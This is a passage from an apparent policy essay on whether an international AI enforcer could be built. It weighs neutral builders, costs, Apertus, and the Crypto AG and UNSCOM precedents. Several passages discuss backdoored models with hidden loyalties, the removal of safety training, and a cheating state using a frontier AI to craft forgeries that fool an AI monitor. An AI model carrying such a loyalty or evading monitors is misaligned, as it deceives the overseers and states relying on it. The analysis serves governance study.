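MacAskill leaves China out of the founding group mainly because he presumes the United States wouldn't accept it. He also thinks a small group can agree faster. American negotiators kept the Intelsat talks away from the United Nations for similar reasons. They feared that the Soviet Union would cause delays and that developing countries would demand one vote each.

He also prefers democracies as founders because he expects them to be better at reflection and compromise, and he thinks several democracies are less likely to slide into dictatorship than one. Forethought cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of respondents approved of government by the military or a strong leader, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join an AGI project. The same note argues that replacing one ruler with a government representing a hundred million people multiplies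 the number of people represented by a hundred million, and that extending representation to everyone multiplies it by only about another ten in its comparison.

These arguments concern who would govern well, but an enforcer also has to be acceptable to the states it polices, and China is among those that other countries would most want it to restrain. China also has nuclear weapons, so excluding it matters even if leaving out a billion people may look like a small loss on a logarithmic scale. Forethought recognises that outsiders might steal the weights or attack data centres, and recommends offering them large benefits and credible reassurances. If the project were building an enforcer, the reassurances would be harder to provide than the benefits.

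Forethought says a project led by the United Nations would have more legitimacy and a better chance of including China, but expects it to be less feasible, to require more concessions to authoritarian countries and to get stuck in the Security Council. If every country had one vote, about a hundred small countries would each have at least a hundred times as many votes per person as the United States. If the five permanent members of the Security Council kept their vetoes, each could protect itself from the enforcer. Still, the case for the UN is stronger for an enforcer than for a commercial AGI project, because a company can sell software without China's consent, while an enforcer that China regards as an enemy weapon may start the war it was meant to prevent. A UN project would still have to hire engineers and put its data centres somewhere, so it would still have the problems of the contractor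 and the host.

### Critics of a single project

Some of the best criticism comes from Forethought's own *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which concludes, very tentatively, that merging Western AI development into one project would probably do more harm than good. A single project would be more bureaucratic and perhaps less inventive. Hausenloy and colleagues also admit that varied research groups would probably make faster progress on safety than one central institution.

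The effect on security is hard to predict. A single project has fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them, but it is also a more valuable target, so rivals will attack it harder and sooner. Including more countries also brings in more people who might be spies. Klaus Fuchs, perhaps the most important Soviet spy in the Manhattan Project, was a British citizen. Security strict enough to stop states from stealing the weights could mean intrusive vetting, windowless rooms and a ban on personal phones, which many AI researchers would hate. Such security would also make it harder for member governments to check one another's work.

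Forethought's main worry is concentration of power. When several companies compete, each has experts who can spot misconduct at the others and a reason to expose it. With one project, a secret loyalty would be easier to hide. The members could write checks and balances into the treaty, but a project that had become powerful enough might ignore them. MacAskill shares some of these doubts and has become more hesitant about an international project since he wrote the proposal, partly because he now thinks that ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to solve alignment.

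Competition is harder to arrange for an enforcer, because two systems that could each overpower any state might fight each other. But the members could have competing companies work on one system. One could build it, and another could search it for hidden loyalties and earn a large bonus for finding any. If both companies were American, the arrangement would reassure Germany more than China.

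## Whether neutral states or international civil servants could build one

China might accept an enforcer more readily if someone outside the US-China rivalry built it. The builder could be Switzerland, Singapore, a UN agency or a group of middle powers, though most rich middle powers are American allies. The great powers might pressure any of these candidates, but a builder must first have the technical ability, and none of them has yet trained a frontier system.

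### Switzerland's Apertus

The best test so far is Apertus, a language model that two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) and released in September 2025. The paper *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) lists about a hundred people who worked on the model or advised, 17 of them in the core team.

The team used Alps, a public supercomputer with 10,752 Nvidia chips, and ran up to 4,096 at once. It trained two models, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, on 15 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) from 1,811 languages. The larger model took about 6.74 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and 6 million chip-hours. The team published the weights, the code, the data preparation scripts and copies of the models saved during training, so outsiders can check how it made the models. It also excluded every website whose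 owner had opted out of AI training, including text copied before the owner opted out.

The team compared its larger model with Llama 3.3, a model of the same size that the American company Meta had released nine months earlier.

| Test (percentage correct) | Apertus 70B | Llama 3.3 70B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 69.6 | 87.5 |
| Competition mathematics (Hendrycks Math) | 30.8 | 60.3 |
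| Graduate-level science (GPQA, where guessing gives 25) | 30.6 | 59.6 |
| Questions about Switzerland | 67.2 | 74.3 |

The American model even knew more about Switzerland, but Apertus did better at translating Romansh, the smallest of the country's four national languages. Part of the gap in mathematics is because Apertus hadn't yet gone through reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that most of its competitors had received.

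Llama wasn't a frontier model either. Federico Magnolfi, whose company builds products on Apertus, estimates in Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* that Apertus was about two years behind the best American models at launch. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, a two-year gap means the leader can complete tasks about 100 times as long.

The successor, Apertus 1.5, came out in July 2026. It accepts images and reasons better, but it is an extension of the first model. According to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland*, the team trained the larger version on 2 trillion more tokens, adding about 13% to the original 15 trillion. Magnolfi's colleague Damiano Binaghi told Swissinfo that Apertus 1.5 still trails other downloadable models at multi-step tasks, which are most of what an enforcer would do. The team plans to release version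 2.0 in 2027.

Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, said in the CSCS (2026) announcement that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". So Apertus shows what a small country can do with a university team and a shared computer, but not what the same country could do if both superpowers asked it to build an enforcer and helped to pay.

It does show how much a neutral builder would depend on foreign suppliers. A fault in Nvidia's driver software slowed the training unpredictably, and the team had to work around it. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) says that help from Nvidia and from HPE, the American company that built Alps, was instrumental to the project's success. Thomas Schulthess, the director of CSCS, argues in Netzwoche's *Wie das CSCS und Apertus die KI-Zukunft der Schweiz sichern* (2026) that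 a country can be digitally sovereign but not autonomous.

### The price of a frontier training run

A neutral builder might not fail for lack of chips, though until recently most people assumed it would. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. That is at most about 15 times as many as Apertus used. He also wrote that better algorithms had contributed more to recent progress than bigger training runs.

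The cost of a run with 10²⁶ operations depends mainly on how well the builder uses its chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists the theoretical maximum for an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, as 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. A skilled developer might get 40% of that. The Apertus team, using a very similar chip and more precise arithmetic, got about 312 trillion a second (6.74 × 10²⁴ operations divided by 6 million chip-hours). The table uses these assumed values: 90 days for the run, $3 an hour to rent a chip, $40,000 to buy one with its share of servers and cables, and 1.1 kilowatts per chip, including cooling.

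| | Skilled developer | At Apertus's speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip-hours | 35 million | 89 million |
| Chips | 16,000 | 41,000 |
| Cost of renting | $105 million | $270 million |
| Cost of buying | $650 million | $1.6 billion |
| Electricity | 18 megawatts | 45 megawatts |

Crashes and idle time would raise the figures in the second column by about half, judging by the Apertus team's estimate of how long repeating its own run would take. Many countries could still afford this. Alps could do the run in a year to a year and a half if nobody else used it. JUPITER, a public supercomputer in Germany with about 24,000 similar chips, would need five to eight months.

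The figure of 10²⁶ may understate what a newcomer would need, though. Kaplan's statement covers most of the year's Claude models and may leave out the strongest. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), guesses that Anthropic's Fable 5.0 used about three times as many operations, and that a model the company plans to start training in January 2027 will use about 15 times as many. At Apertus's speed, renting the computing power for the January run would cost around $4 billion. Anthropic also believes that it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026), so a beginner would probably get a worse model from the same number of operations.

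### Know-how and the experiments behind it

The final training run is a small part of what a leading company spends. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, or about $40 billion a year. The $270 million run in the table would be less than 1% of that annual figure. Anthropic uses much of its compute to serve customers, whom a neutral builder wouldn't have, but research is expensive too. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent about $9.7 billion in total in 2025, including $4.1 billion on compute for research and training and $2.7 billion on running models for customers.

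Developers use research compute to try out ideas, most of which fail. A newcomer that already knew which ideas worked could skip most of these experiments, so if Kaplan is right about algorithms, a neutral builder may need the leaders' knowledge more than their chips. *My picture of the present in AI* includes a guess that algorithms account for 60 to 80% of all progress. The leading companies publish little of what they learn, and Anthropic wouldn't let METR publish evidence that might speed up other developers.

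A builder that can't obtain this knowledge has to rediscover it, and for that it needs chips again. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

A neutral builder with researchers as good and as numerous as the leader's but a tenth of the compute would progress at about 35% of the leader's pace (0.1^0.45). To keep up by hiring alone, it would need about six and a half times as many researchers. The exponents are rough guesses, and the formula leaves out what a follower can copy from published work, but the result still suggests that compute and know-how aren't really separate obstacles.

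Small experiments can also mislead. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that some techniques hardly help small models but help large ones a lot. In his invented example, a technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. A builder that could run only small tests might throw this technique away, but a company that has trained several large models would already know not to.

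Much of the missing knowledge is about data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on every combination of public recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes had made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-millionth of a frontier run, so the proportions may differ at full size. The result is encouraging for a neutral builder because these datasets are open to everyone, but less so for one that follows Apertus's strict copyright rules. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, a national research programme, told Swissinfo that giving up some data to be fully open has "consequences on performance and general capabilities".

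### How the candidates compare

In the table below, the middle powers are Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. The OpenAI figures are for the end of 2025 and come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. An H100 equivalent is a quantity of chips that can do as much work as one H100.

| | Leading company | Switzerland | Singapore | Seven middle powers | UN agency |
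| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Money | Anthropic spends about $40 billion a year on compute | That is over a third of federal spending | That is over a third of government spending | That is about 0.2% of their combined output | The UN's whole regular budget is about $3.5 billion |
| Chips | OpenAI had 1.7 million H100 equivalents | 10,752 in Alps | 320 in ASPIRE 2A+, a national supercomputer | About 24,000 in JUPITER alone | No AI supercomputer |
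| Electricity | OpenAI used 1.9 gigawatts | The whole country averages 6.6 gigawatts | About the same as Switzerland | About 400 gigawatts together | Whatever the host supplies |
| Staff | Several thousand | About a hundred on Apertus | A target of 15,000 AI practitioners of all kinds | Many strong researchers, most of them at companies | About 300 at the test-ban organisation |

Switzerland and Singapore have large national reserves and could each pay for a training run, but they couldn't match a leading company year after year. Electricity would be the first limit. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* reports that OpenAI expects to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. Twelve gigawatts, for example, would be nearly twice Switzerland's total electricity use. Singapore is so short of land and power that it stopped approving new data centres for about three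 years from 2019.

The seven middle powers have enough money and electricity. They also make much of the equipment that chip factories need, though Nvidia designs most of the chips and Taiwan manufactures them. So far they have mostly worked separately. In 2025 the European Commission announced that it wanted several "gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced AI chips each. One could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about six weeks, even at Apertus's speed per chip. The same year, Nvidia promised more than 260,000 chips to South Korea's government and companies. France has Mistral, Europe's best-known AI developer, and Singapore's SEA-LION project adapts other developers' models to Southeast Asian languages. In September 2026 the Swiss AI Initiative, the programme behind Apertus, reported on a summit where developers of open models discussed working together worldwide. None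 of these projects has reached the frontier.

A neutral builder would also need American permission to buy enough chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that exempted 18 close partners from limits on importing advanced chips. Switzerland and Singapore weren't among them, and each could have imported only about 50,000 over the following years. That quota would have covered the 41,000 chips needed for a training run at Apertus's speed, with few left over for experiments. The Trump administration withdrew the rule before companies had to comply. The US government could allow the sale if it wanted a neutral enforcer, but it could also stop a neutral project it disliked.

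Staff may be the hardest input to buy. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered some researchers packages worth over $100 million. *Trends in economic inputs to AI*, extrapolating from that year's figures, projected 7,400 employees at OpenAI in 2027 and 14,000 at Anthropic. The Apertus team's work suggests that far fewer people can train a decent model. But a frontier project would probably need at least a few dozen people who had worked on one before, and nearly all of them work for American or Chinese companies. They would bring the know-how, but they would also keep their nationality and perhaps some loyalty to a former employer.

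An enforcer also needs specialised data that isn't on the web. Switzerland, for example, has no collection of satellite photographs of foreign missile sites. The United States and China could each supply examples of the other's cheating. The combined set might be more balanced than one either country would collect by itself, but both would withhold anything that revealed how their own spies worked.

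The builder would also have to keep the weights secret. Apertus doesn't show whether a neutral builder could do this, because its makers released the weights. Researchers at RAND concluded in 2024 that no developer could yet protect its weights against a determined effort by the most capable states. Small states and international bodies are even less prepared. In 2019 hackers broke into dozens of UN servers in Geneva and Vienna, and the UN did not disclose the breach until journalists found out. Now that AI models can break into well-secured company networks, a neutral builder would probably need help from a great power's security services. That power's rivals would then worry about what those services had learned.

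### What international organisations have built

CERN is the best argument that international civil servants could build one. Its Large Hadron Collider, a ring 27 kilometres long, is the most powerful particle accelerator in the world. An electrical fault damaged it nine days after it started in 2008 and stopped it for over a year, but by 2012 physicists had used it to find the Higgs boson. CERN employs about 2,700 people, spends well over a billion Swiss francs a year and uses about 150 megawatts of electricity on average. That is enough power for either training run in the table, and the yearly budget would cover the rent several times over.

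But CERN had plenty of time. Its members approved the collider in 1994, fourteen years before it started, and nobody was likely to overtake them because the United States had cancelled a larger machine in 1993. CERN could also recruit excellent physicists on civil-service pay because no other employer had a comparable machine. An AI project that took fourteen years would be out of date by the time it finished, and its engineers could earn many times more at a company doing the same work. Some might still join because they believed in the project's purpose, as people did at CERN.

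The organisation that monitors the ban on nuclear tests has built something closer to the monitoring system an enforcer would need. Its preparatory commission, in Vienna, has completed over 300 of 337 planned stations and laboratories around the world. They detect vibrations in the ground, the oceans and the air, and sample the air for radioactive particles. The network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests, including the first, in 2006, when it was far from finished. It costs about $130 million a year, which is less than the cost of the slower of the two training runs.

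The network's designers chose a job that a modest organisation could do. The physics of an explosion doesn't change, so a seismometer from 2006 is still useful. The staff in Vienna analyse the signals and send the results to member states, which judge whether somebody has tested a bomb. Some of the best software came from outside, including a program by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley that finds events the analysts missed. An AI monitor designed the same way would collect evidence well and leave governments to make any accusations.

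ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France, shows how joint construction can add delay and expense. China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States agreed in 2006 to build it together for about €5 billion, and hoped to switch it on in 2016. Under the schedule announced in 2024, research operations begin in 2034, and the cost has passed €20 billion. Fusion is difficult and the pandemic contributed to the delay, but the members also made the project harder by dividing the work so that each member's industry would learn from it. They supply most of the reactor as finished parts. Europe and South Korea each made some of the nine sections of the reactor's steel vessel, and the edges of the first sections to arrive needed repairs before they could be welded together.

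Dividing a training run in this way would work badly, because if seven members each prepared a seventh of the data by their own standards, somebody would have to redo it all. CERN's approach to procurement is better. It generally buys from the cheapest bidder that meets the specification, but a company from a country that has had less than its share of contracts can win the contract by matching the lowest price if its own bid was close. A similar rule for an AI project would spread some of the money among the members without dividing the model among them.

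UN staffing rules would cause more trouble. The UN bases professional salaries on the best-paid national civil service, so even its most senior officials earn a few hundred thousand dollars at most. Under its Charter, competence comes first in hiring, but staff should also come from as many countries as possible, and officials calculate how many each country should have. Hiring this way would build trust but slow the project, since few countries have anyone who has trained a frontier model. The test-ban organisation normally limits professional staff to seven years. The same limit in an enforcer project would prevent a permanent clique, but every departing engineer would go home knowing how to build a powerful attacker.

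A UN agency could avoid most of these rules by hiring a company to do the technical work. The company would then have most of the know-how, as in a multinational project, and the agency could supervise it only with enough experts of its own to notice when the company was wrong.

### Starting from somebody else's weights

A neutral builder short of know-how could download a finished model and train it further, and would pay only for the later stages of training. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* rates GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the best downloadable model at cyber tasks in October 2026, with scores that the best closed models had reached six or seven months earlier. That gap is much shorter than Apertus's two years.

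Singapore's SEA-LION has already built versions on several companies' models as well as on Apertus. Teo told Swissinfo that his group chose Apertus for one version because researchers sometimes "need to know exactly what data was used and how it was trained". An enforcer's members would have an even greater need to know this. Z.ai publishes its weights but not everything that went into them, so Americans would wonder what an enforcer built on them had learned to overlook.

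Hernández-Cano and colleagues warn that anyone can train away a downloadable model's safety rules, so a neutral builder could also use further training to remove habits it disapproved of. But it could not deliberately remove a hidden loyalty without first finding it, and auditors who could only question models have failed to find even narrow loyalties. The original developer might therefore keep some of the builder's advantage in a system it had never officially worked on.

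A fully open model would be safer because its data is public. OLMo 2, from the American nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, scored 44.3 on the mathematics test where Apertus scored 30.8, with fewer than half as many weights. But publishing data doesn't mean anyone has checked it. A person reading Apertus's 15 trillion tokens day and night would need more than 80,000 years, so the members would have to rely on software to search for anything suspicious. They would also start from a much weaker model than GLM-5.3.

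Borrowing a model also postpones learning how to train one. If Z.ai stopped publishing its weights next year, the neutral builder would have an ageing model and no experience of training one from scratch.

### Whether an enforcer needs to be at the frontier

A monitoring AI may not need to be at the frontier. One two years behind could still compare electricity use with declared chip numbers, look for new buildings in satellite images and read customs records in any language. The treaty could also give inspectors access that no spy has. Hidden data centres are much easier to find if every member must let inspectors visit any large building on a day's notice. People could check the important cases, and members could run more copies of a cheap model when they wanted a closer look.

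A cheating state could use a better AI to fool the monitor. A frontier model could test thousands of forged shipping records against a copy of the monitor until it found some that passed. The monitor's operators could keep its weights secret and rely on evidence that is hard to forge, such as heat from a building or seals on chips. That would help, but a monitor based on a downloadable model would still be vulnerable, because the cheating state would already have most of its weights.

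A penalty agent could also manage with modest abilities if the members had connected it to their banks and data centres beforehand, because freezing an account depends more on authority than on intelligence. But an enforcer that has to overpower an unwilling great power must beat that country's AI systems, including unreleased ones. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic had three unreleased models by November 2026 and that the newest was well ahead of its best public one. A neutral builder six months behind the public frontier would be even further behind the models a government could obtain from its own companies.

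The treaty could hold back the leading AI developers while a neutral builder catches up. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that AI companies adopt common limits on how capable their models may become, and cross each one only when they have become good enough at monitoring and understanding AI. Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared limits but pointed out weaknesses in Pachocki's main measure. Pachocki's limits would be voluntary, but if a treaty made similar ones binding, a neutral builder would have a fixed target, and the superpowers could allow it to go slightly beyond the limit. It could then work slowly, like CERN, and still end up with the strongest system in the world.

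Such a limit would be harder to police, though, if training took fewer chips. backslashN points out that many proposed agreements rely on monitoring large collections of chips, which works badly if frontier models need fewer than people thought. The 16,000 chips that might let a small country build an enforcer would draw about 18 megawatts, roughly as much as a large factory, and a state breaking the treaty could hide them far more easily than a data centre the size of those OpenAI uses.

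## Whether a neutral builder would stay independent

Even if a neutral country or a UN agency got the chips, staff and know-how and built a working enforcer, the United States and China would each want to know whether the other had secretly taken control of the project, and whether the builder might keep the system's power for itself. Governments have trusted neutral suppliers and international inspectors with their secrets before, and in two well-documented cases foreign intelligence services exploited that trust.

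### Crypto AG

During the Cold War, a government that couldn't make its own cipher machines could buy them from Crypto AG, a company in Zug, Switzerland. Its founder, the Swedish engineer Boris Hagelin, had made a fortune from a machine that the US Army used in the Second World War. According to Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, he moved the business to Switzerland in the early 1950s because Swedish taxes were high and Swedish intelligence wouldn't approve sales to countries such as Indonesia, Turkey and Egypt.

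Hagelin was less independent than his customers supposed. He had an unwritten agreement with his friend William Friedman, of the US National Security Agency, to sell secure machines only to countries friendly to the United States and to sell everyone else machines the agency could break. In June 1970 the CIA and its West German counterpart, the BND, each secretly bought half of the company. Its shares belonged to whoever held the certificates, and the Liechtenstein law firm that had set up this arrangement didn't discuss its clients. The BND sold its half to the CIA in 1994, and the CIA kept the company until 2018.

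In *Operation Rubicon*, Dobson, Dymydiuk and Mainwaring count more than sixty customer countries, including Argentina, Egypt, India, Iran and Libya. Italy and Greece were targets even though they were NATO allies of both owners. According to Dobson (2020), in a journal article also titled *Operation Rubicon*, only Germany, Sweden and Switzerland were immune.

Most of the company's employees didn't know that the machines they sold were rigged. When a customer grew suspicious, the company covered up the problem or sold an upgrade that was no more secure. In 1992, Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen, Hans Bühler, and questioned him for nine months about the rigging, which he knew nothing about.

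The Swiss authorities missed several chances to uncover the operation, according to *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by GPDel, the Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight committee. In 1977 Crypto AG's former head of research told the federal police that German and American intelligence owned the company and had ordered weaknesses in the machines for export. Army signals specialists recommended obtaining a suspect machine from abroad, which took until 1982. A year later they concluded that they could neither prove nor rule out tampering, although the circuits didn't quite match the manual. After Bühler came home and the media took up his story, the police interviewed him and 20 other people connected with the company. Only two could describe any tampering, and the police finished their inquiry in May 1995 without finding out who owned the company.

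By then Swiss foreign intelligence had reliable information, dating from the autumn of 1993, that foreign services were behind the company, but it told the police that it had no sign of this. It wanted to read the customers' messages too, and it later got the technical details it needed with American consent. Only the head of the service and one or two colleagues knew about the foreign ties at any one time. The service did not tell any defence minister about them until August 2019.

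The committee concluded that Switzerland shared responsibility for what Crypto AG did, and that the Swiss intelligence service was wrong not to inform ministers. But the committee considered the cooperation lawful, because Swiss law lets the service and a foreign one jointly use a Swiss company to spy on other states. Experts disagree about whether the affair broke the law of neutrality. The international lawyer Oliver Diggelmann told Swissinfo that it clearly did, while the political scientist Laurent Goetschel thinks the question is relevant only if the authorities knew.

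Like a rigged cipher machine, a model with a hidden loyalty does its official job while serving somebody else. An intelligence service could probably corrupt a neutral country's enforcer project in the same way, without the government's knowledge or with the help of a few officials. The committee also noted that foreign services may want to use Swiss companies as cover because other countries trust Switzerland. A reputation for neutrality therefore makes a country a more acceptable builder but also a more attractive target for these services.

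### The UN inspectors in Iraq

The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) depended on governments from the beginning. The Security Council created it in 1991 to disarm Iraq, and most of its inspectors were on loan from governments, which continued to pay them. Iraq often learned where the inspectors were going and hid things before they arrived. According to a press report reposted by Global Policy Forum, a special UNSCOM unit began electronic surveillance with equipment from the United States in February 1996 to find out how Iraq did this.

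When newspapers reported in January 1999 that Washington had exploited this work, the American government confirmed part of the story. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* reports that the government admitted installing equipment to intercept the coded radio messages of Iraq's security services, and said that UNSCOM had asked for this help and that UN resolutions called for it. The Washington Post reported that the Americans gave UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, and his American deputy the parts of the intercepts about weapons and kept the rest.

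The rest was valuable because the organisations that hid Iraq's weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein. American officials blamed Iraq for this overlap. One asked Time whether eavesdroppers who overheard something useful by accident were "supposed to put our fingers in our ears". The question would be even harder for an enforcer, which would collect far more than a few radio intercepts.

Other claims remained in dispute. The newspapers reported that the intercepts had helped the United States choose targets for air strikes on Iraq in December 1998. In March 1999 the Post described the separate eavesdropping operation mentioned earlier, which had nothing to do with banned weapons. *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, in Arms Control Today, reports that American spokesmen wouldn't comment directly, and that Butler, his predecessor Rolf Ekeus and UN Secretary-General Kofi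 Annan all denied knowing about it. An article on the Federation of American Scientists website (FAS 1999) notes that press accounts hardly agreed on which agencies were involved or what they had done. It adds that France and Russia also used inspectors as spies.

Iraq had already stopped the inspections before the revelations. It banned them in August 1998 and banned monitoring in October, and the inspectors left just before the December air strikes. But the scandal made it much harder for UNSCOM to return. Butler announced in February 1999 that he wouldn't seek another term, and that December the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new body, UNMOVIC. UN weapons inspectors didn't go back to Iraq until November 2002. If an enforcer lost its members' trust, they could go without monitoring for just as long, perhaps after they had disarmed.

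### What the law can protect

The Security Council wanted UNMOVIC to be more independent, so it required the staff to be international civil servants under Article 100 of the UN Charter. Their head, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but refused to give them any in return.

Article 100 of the UN Charter forbids UN staff to seek or take instructions from any government, and forbids member states to try to influence them. Staff also sign a declaration of loyalty to the UN when they join. A 1946 convention protects them from prosecution and lawsuits over their official work, and bars governments from searching UN premises. If these rules covered the enforcer's engineers, an engineer who refused her government's order to build a hidden loyalty into it would at least have legal grounds for refusing.

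Governments have often found ways around these rules. During the Cold War, most Soviet staff at the UN were on loan from their government, which could call them back. When one of them, Vladimir Yakimetz, sought asylum in the United States in 1983, the UN did not renew his contract, and the International Court of Justice let that decision stand. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who ran the UN department for Security Council affairs, took orders from Moscow and spied for the CIA before defecting in 1978.

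National quotas have a similar effect on senior posts. The UN tries to recruit from many countries, and some governments have come to treat particular senior posts as theirs. Every head of UN peacekeeping since 1997 has been French. If one government could always choose an enforcer project's head of training, it might be able to influence the training without giving that person any instructions.

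Large donors can also remove officials they dislike. In 2002 the United States paid over a fifth of the budget of the international chemical weapons inspectorate in The Hague. That year it accused the inspectorate's director, José Bustani, of mismanagement. Bustani said the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty. The members dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. An international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded him compensation, but he didn't get his job back.

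The host state has the most direct influence. In the early 1950s, when American senators were looking for communists at the UN's headquarters in New York, Secretary-General Trygve Lie dismissed American staff who had refused to answer the senators' questions. He also let FBI agents work inside the building, until his successor made them leave.

A treaty for an enforcer could improve on this record. It could ban secondment and national posts, and the members could pay ten years of funding in advance so that none of them could threaten to withhold it. But engineers would still have families in their home countries, and the data centres would still be on some country's territory. Article 100 covers only UN staff, so it would not apply to engineers in a Swiss national project, who would answer to the Swiss government.

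### Suppliers and borrowed staff

A builder with perfectly loyal staff could still lose its independence through its suppliers. In 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, and the Associated Press reported that he had lost his Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had never cut off its services to the court, but the court still decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source product. A neutral AI developer would find it much harder to replace its chips.

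| What the builder gets from others | How a foreign government could exploit it | Channels it reopens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI chips | It could block replacements or have a weakness built into the hardware | Custody, secrets |
| Drivers and other chip software | It could use an update to copy the weights or the logs | Custody, secrets, know-how |
| Cloud services | It could order the provider to shut down the project or hand over an unfinished model | Custody, secrets, interval before handover |
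| Staff trained at leading companies | It could recruit one to tamper with training, or learn from them when they return | Hidden loyalty, know-how |
| Downloaded weights | It could plant a loyalty before the developer publishes them | Hidden loyalty |
| Examples of treaty violations | It could leave out its own methods of cheating | Choice of rules |

The Swiss oversight committee concluded that the government had almost no influence over whether foreign encryption suppliers were trustworthy, and therefore needed a domestic industry. No neutral country could build an enforcer using only its domestic industry, since none makes frontier AI chips by itself. Even a domestic supplier can be unreliable. *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020) identifies a second Swiss company, Omnisec, that sold insecure encryption devices to the Swiss government, including its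 own intelligence services.

Most of the suppliers in the table would probably be American. A Swiss enforcer running on Nvidia chips and designed by former OpenAI engineers might look to China like an American system. The builder could balance this by hiring Chinese engineers or starting from a Chinese model, but then both superpowers might be able to get into the system.

### The neutral party's own advantage

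If a neutral builder kept everyone else out, it would have the whole builder's advantage to itself. Switzerland, for example, has about nine million people and no nuclear weapons, but an enforcer that could overpower any country would make it the strongest state on Earth. It would have the sister models, the keys and everybody's secrets. Other states couldn't be sure that a Swiss promise not to abuse this power would last, because today's government can't bind its successors.

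Neutral countries have wanted powerful weapons before. In 1958 the Swiss government declared that its army should have nuclear weapons, and Switzerland didn't fully abandon the idea until 1988. Sweden also had a nuclear weapons programme and gave it up. These decisions are somewhat reassuring, but both countries had wanted the bomb for defence in a world where others already had it, and a few warheads would never have let Switzerland dominate anyone. The Crypto AG affair is less reassuring, because Swiss intelligence discovered a secret advantage over other countries and chose to share in it.

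A neutral builder could misuse the system without wanting world domination. A country with a large banking industry, for example, has a strong interest in the treaty's rules on when the enforcer may freeze accounts. Its engineers might train the system to read those rules narrowly, and they might sincerely believe they were being fair.

A small state would also be in danger shortly before the system was finished. Singapore is smaller than New York City, and a great power could seize its data centres quickly. Each superpower would know that the other could do this, so each might want to seize them first. Switzerland is harder to invade, but China would know that NATO members surround almost all of it.

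### Less suspect than a rival

Defenders of a neutral builder can accept all of this and reply that rivals only have to suspect it less than they suspect each other. In the starting case of the earlier illustration, a rival could tolerate a 40% chance of misuse. If China thinks there is a 60% chance that the United States would misuse an enforcer it had built, China would refuse that system. But suppose China sees a 5% chance that Switzerland would misuse one for itself and, independently, a 20% chance that the United States has secretly captured the Swiss project and will misuse it. The combined risk is 24% (1 − 0.95 × 0.8), so China should accept the Swiss system.

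These numbers are invented, but they show how much the risk depends on the suppliers. If the American chips and engineers led China to raise its estimate of the chance of capture from 20% to 40%, the combined risk would be 43%, and China should refuse. Switzerland's own trustworthiness hardly affects the result. The United States would have to make its own estimate, and any change that reassured one superpower might worry the other.

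The second half of the reply is that both sides could inspect a neutral builder. An American project could hardly let Chinese experts watch its training, because it would fear losing its lead. A neutral builder has no lead to protect from either superpower, at least at the start. The Crypto AG case somewhat supports inspection. The oversight committee believes that the company never sold weak machines to the Swiss government, and considers it important that Swiss officials could test the machines and influence their design. When Swiss specialists examined a finished machine from another country, they couldn't determine whether anyone had tampered with it. The superpowers' experts would therefore probably need to be present throughout the enforcer's development.

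The UNSCOM case suggests that some of those experts may be working for their governments. An expert with access to everything could steal the weights or tamper with the training. Inspection by two sides also protects only those two sides. The CIA and the BND each owned half of Crypto AG and could monitor each other, but this did not protect its customers. The United States and China might similarly agree on an enforcer that favoured both of them, so countries such as India and Brazil would want their own inspectors.

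The reply seems fairly strong for a system that only monitors. The members could keep their weapons, check its findings against their own intelligence and leave if it became biased. For an enforcer that can overpower any state, the reply holds only during construction, because a builder with sole control of the finished system can expel the inspectors.

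## Opening the weights to inspection by all parties

Before an enforcer goes into service, its builder could let experts from every member state examine the weights. They would mainly look for a hidden loyalty, but might also find that the system interprets the treaty in a biased way. Any builder could offer this, whether a superpower, a coalition or a neutral country. Inspection can't remove the engineers' know-how, and examining one model doesn't reveal how many sister models the builder has kept.

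### Fixing the copy

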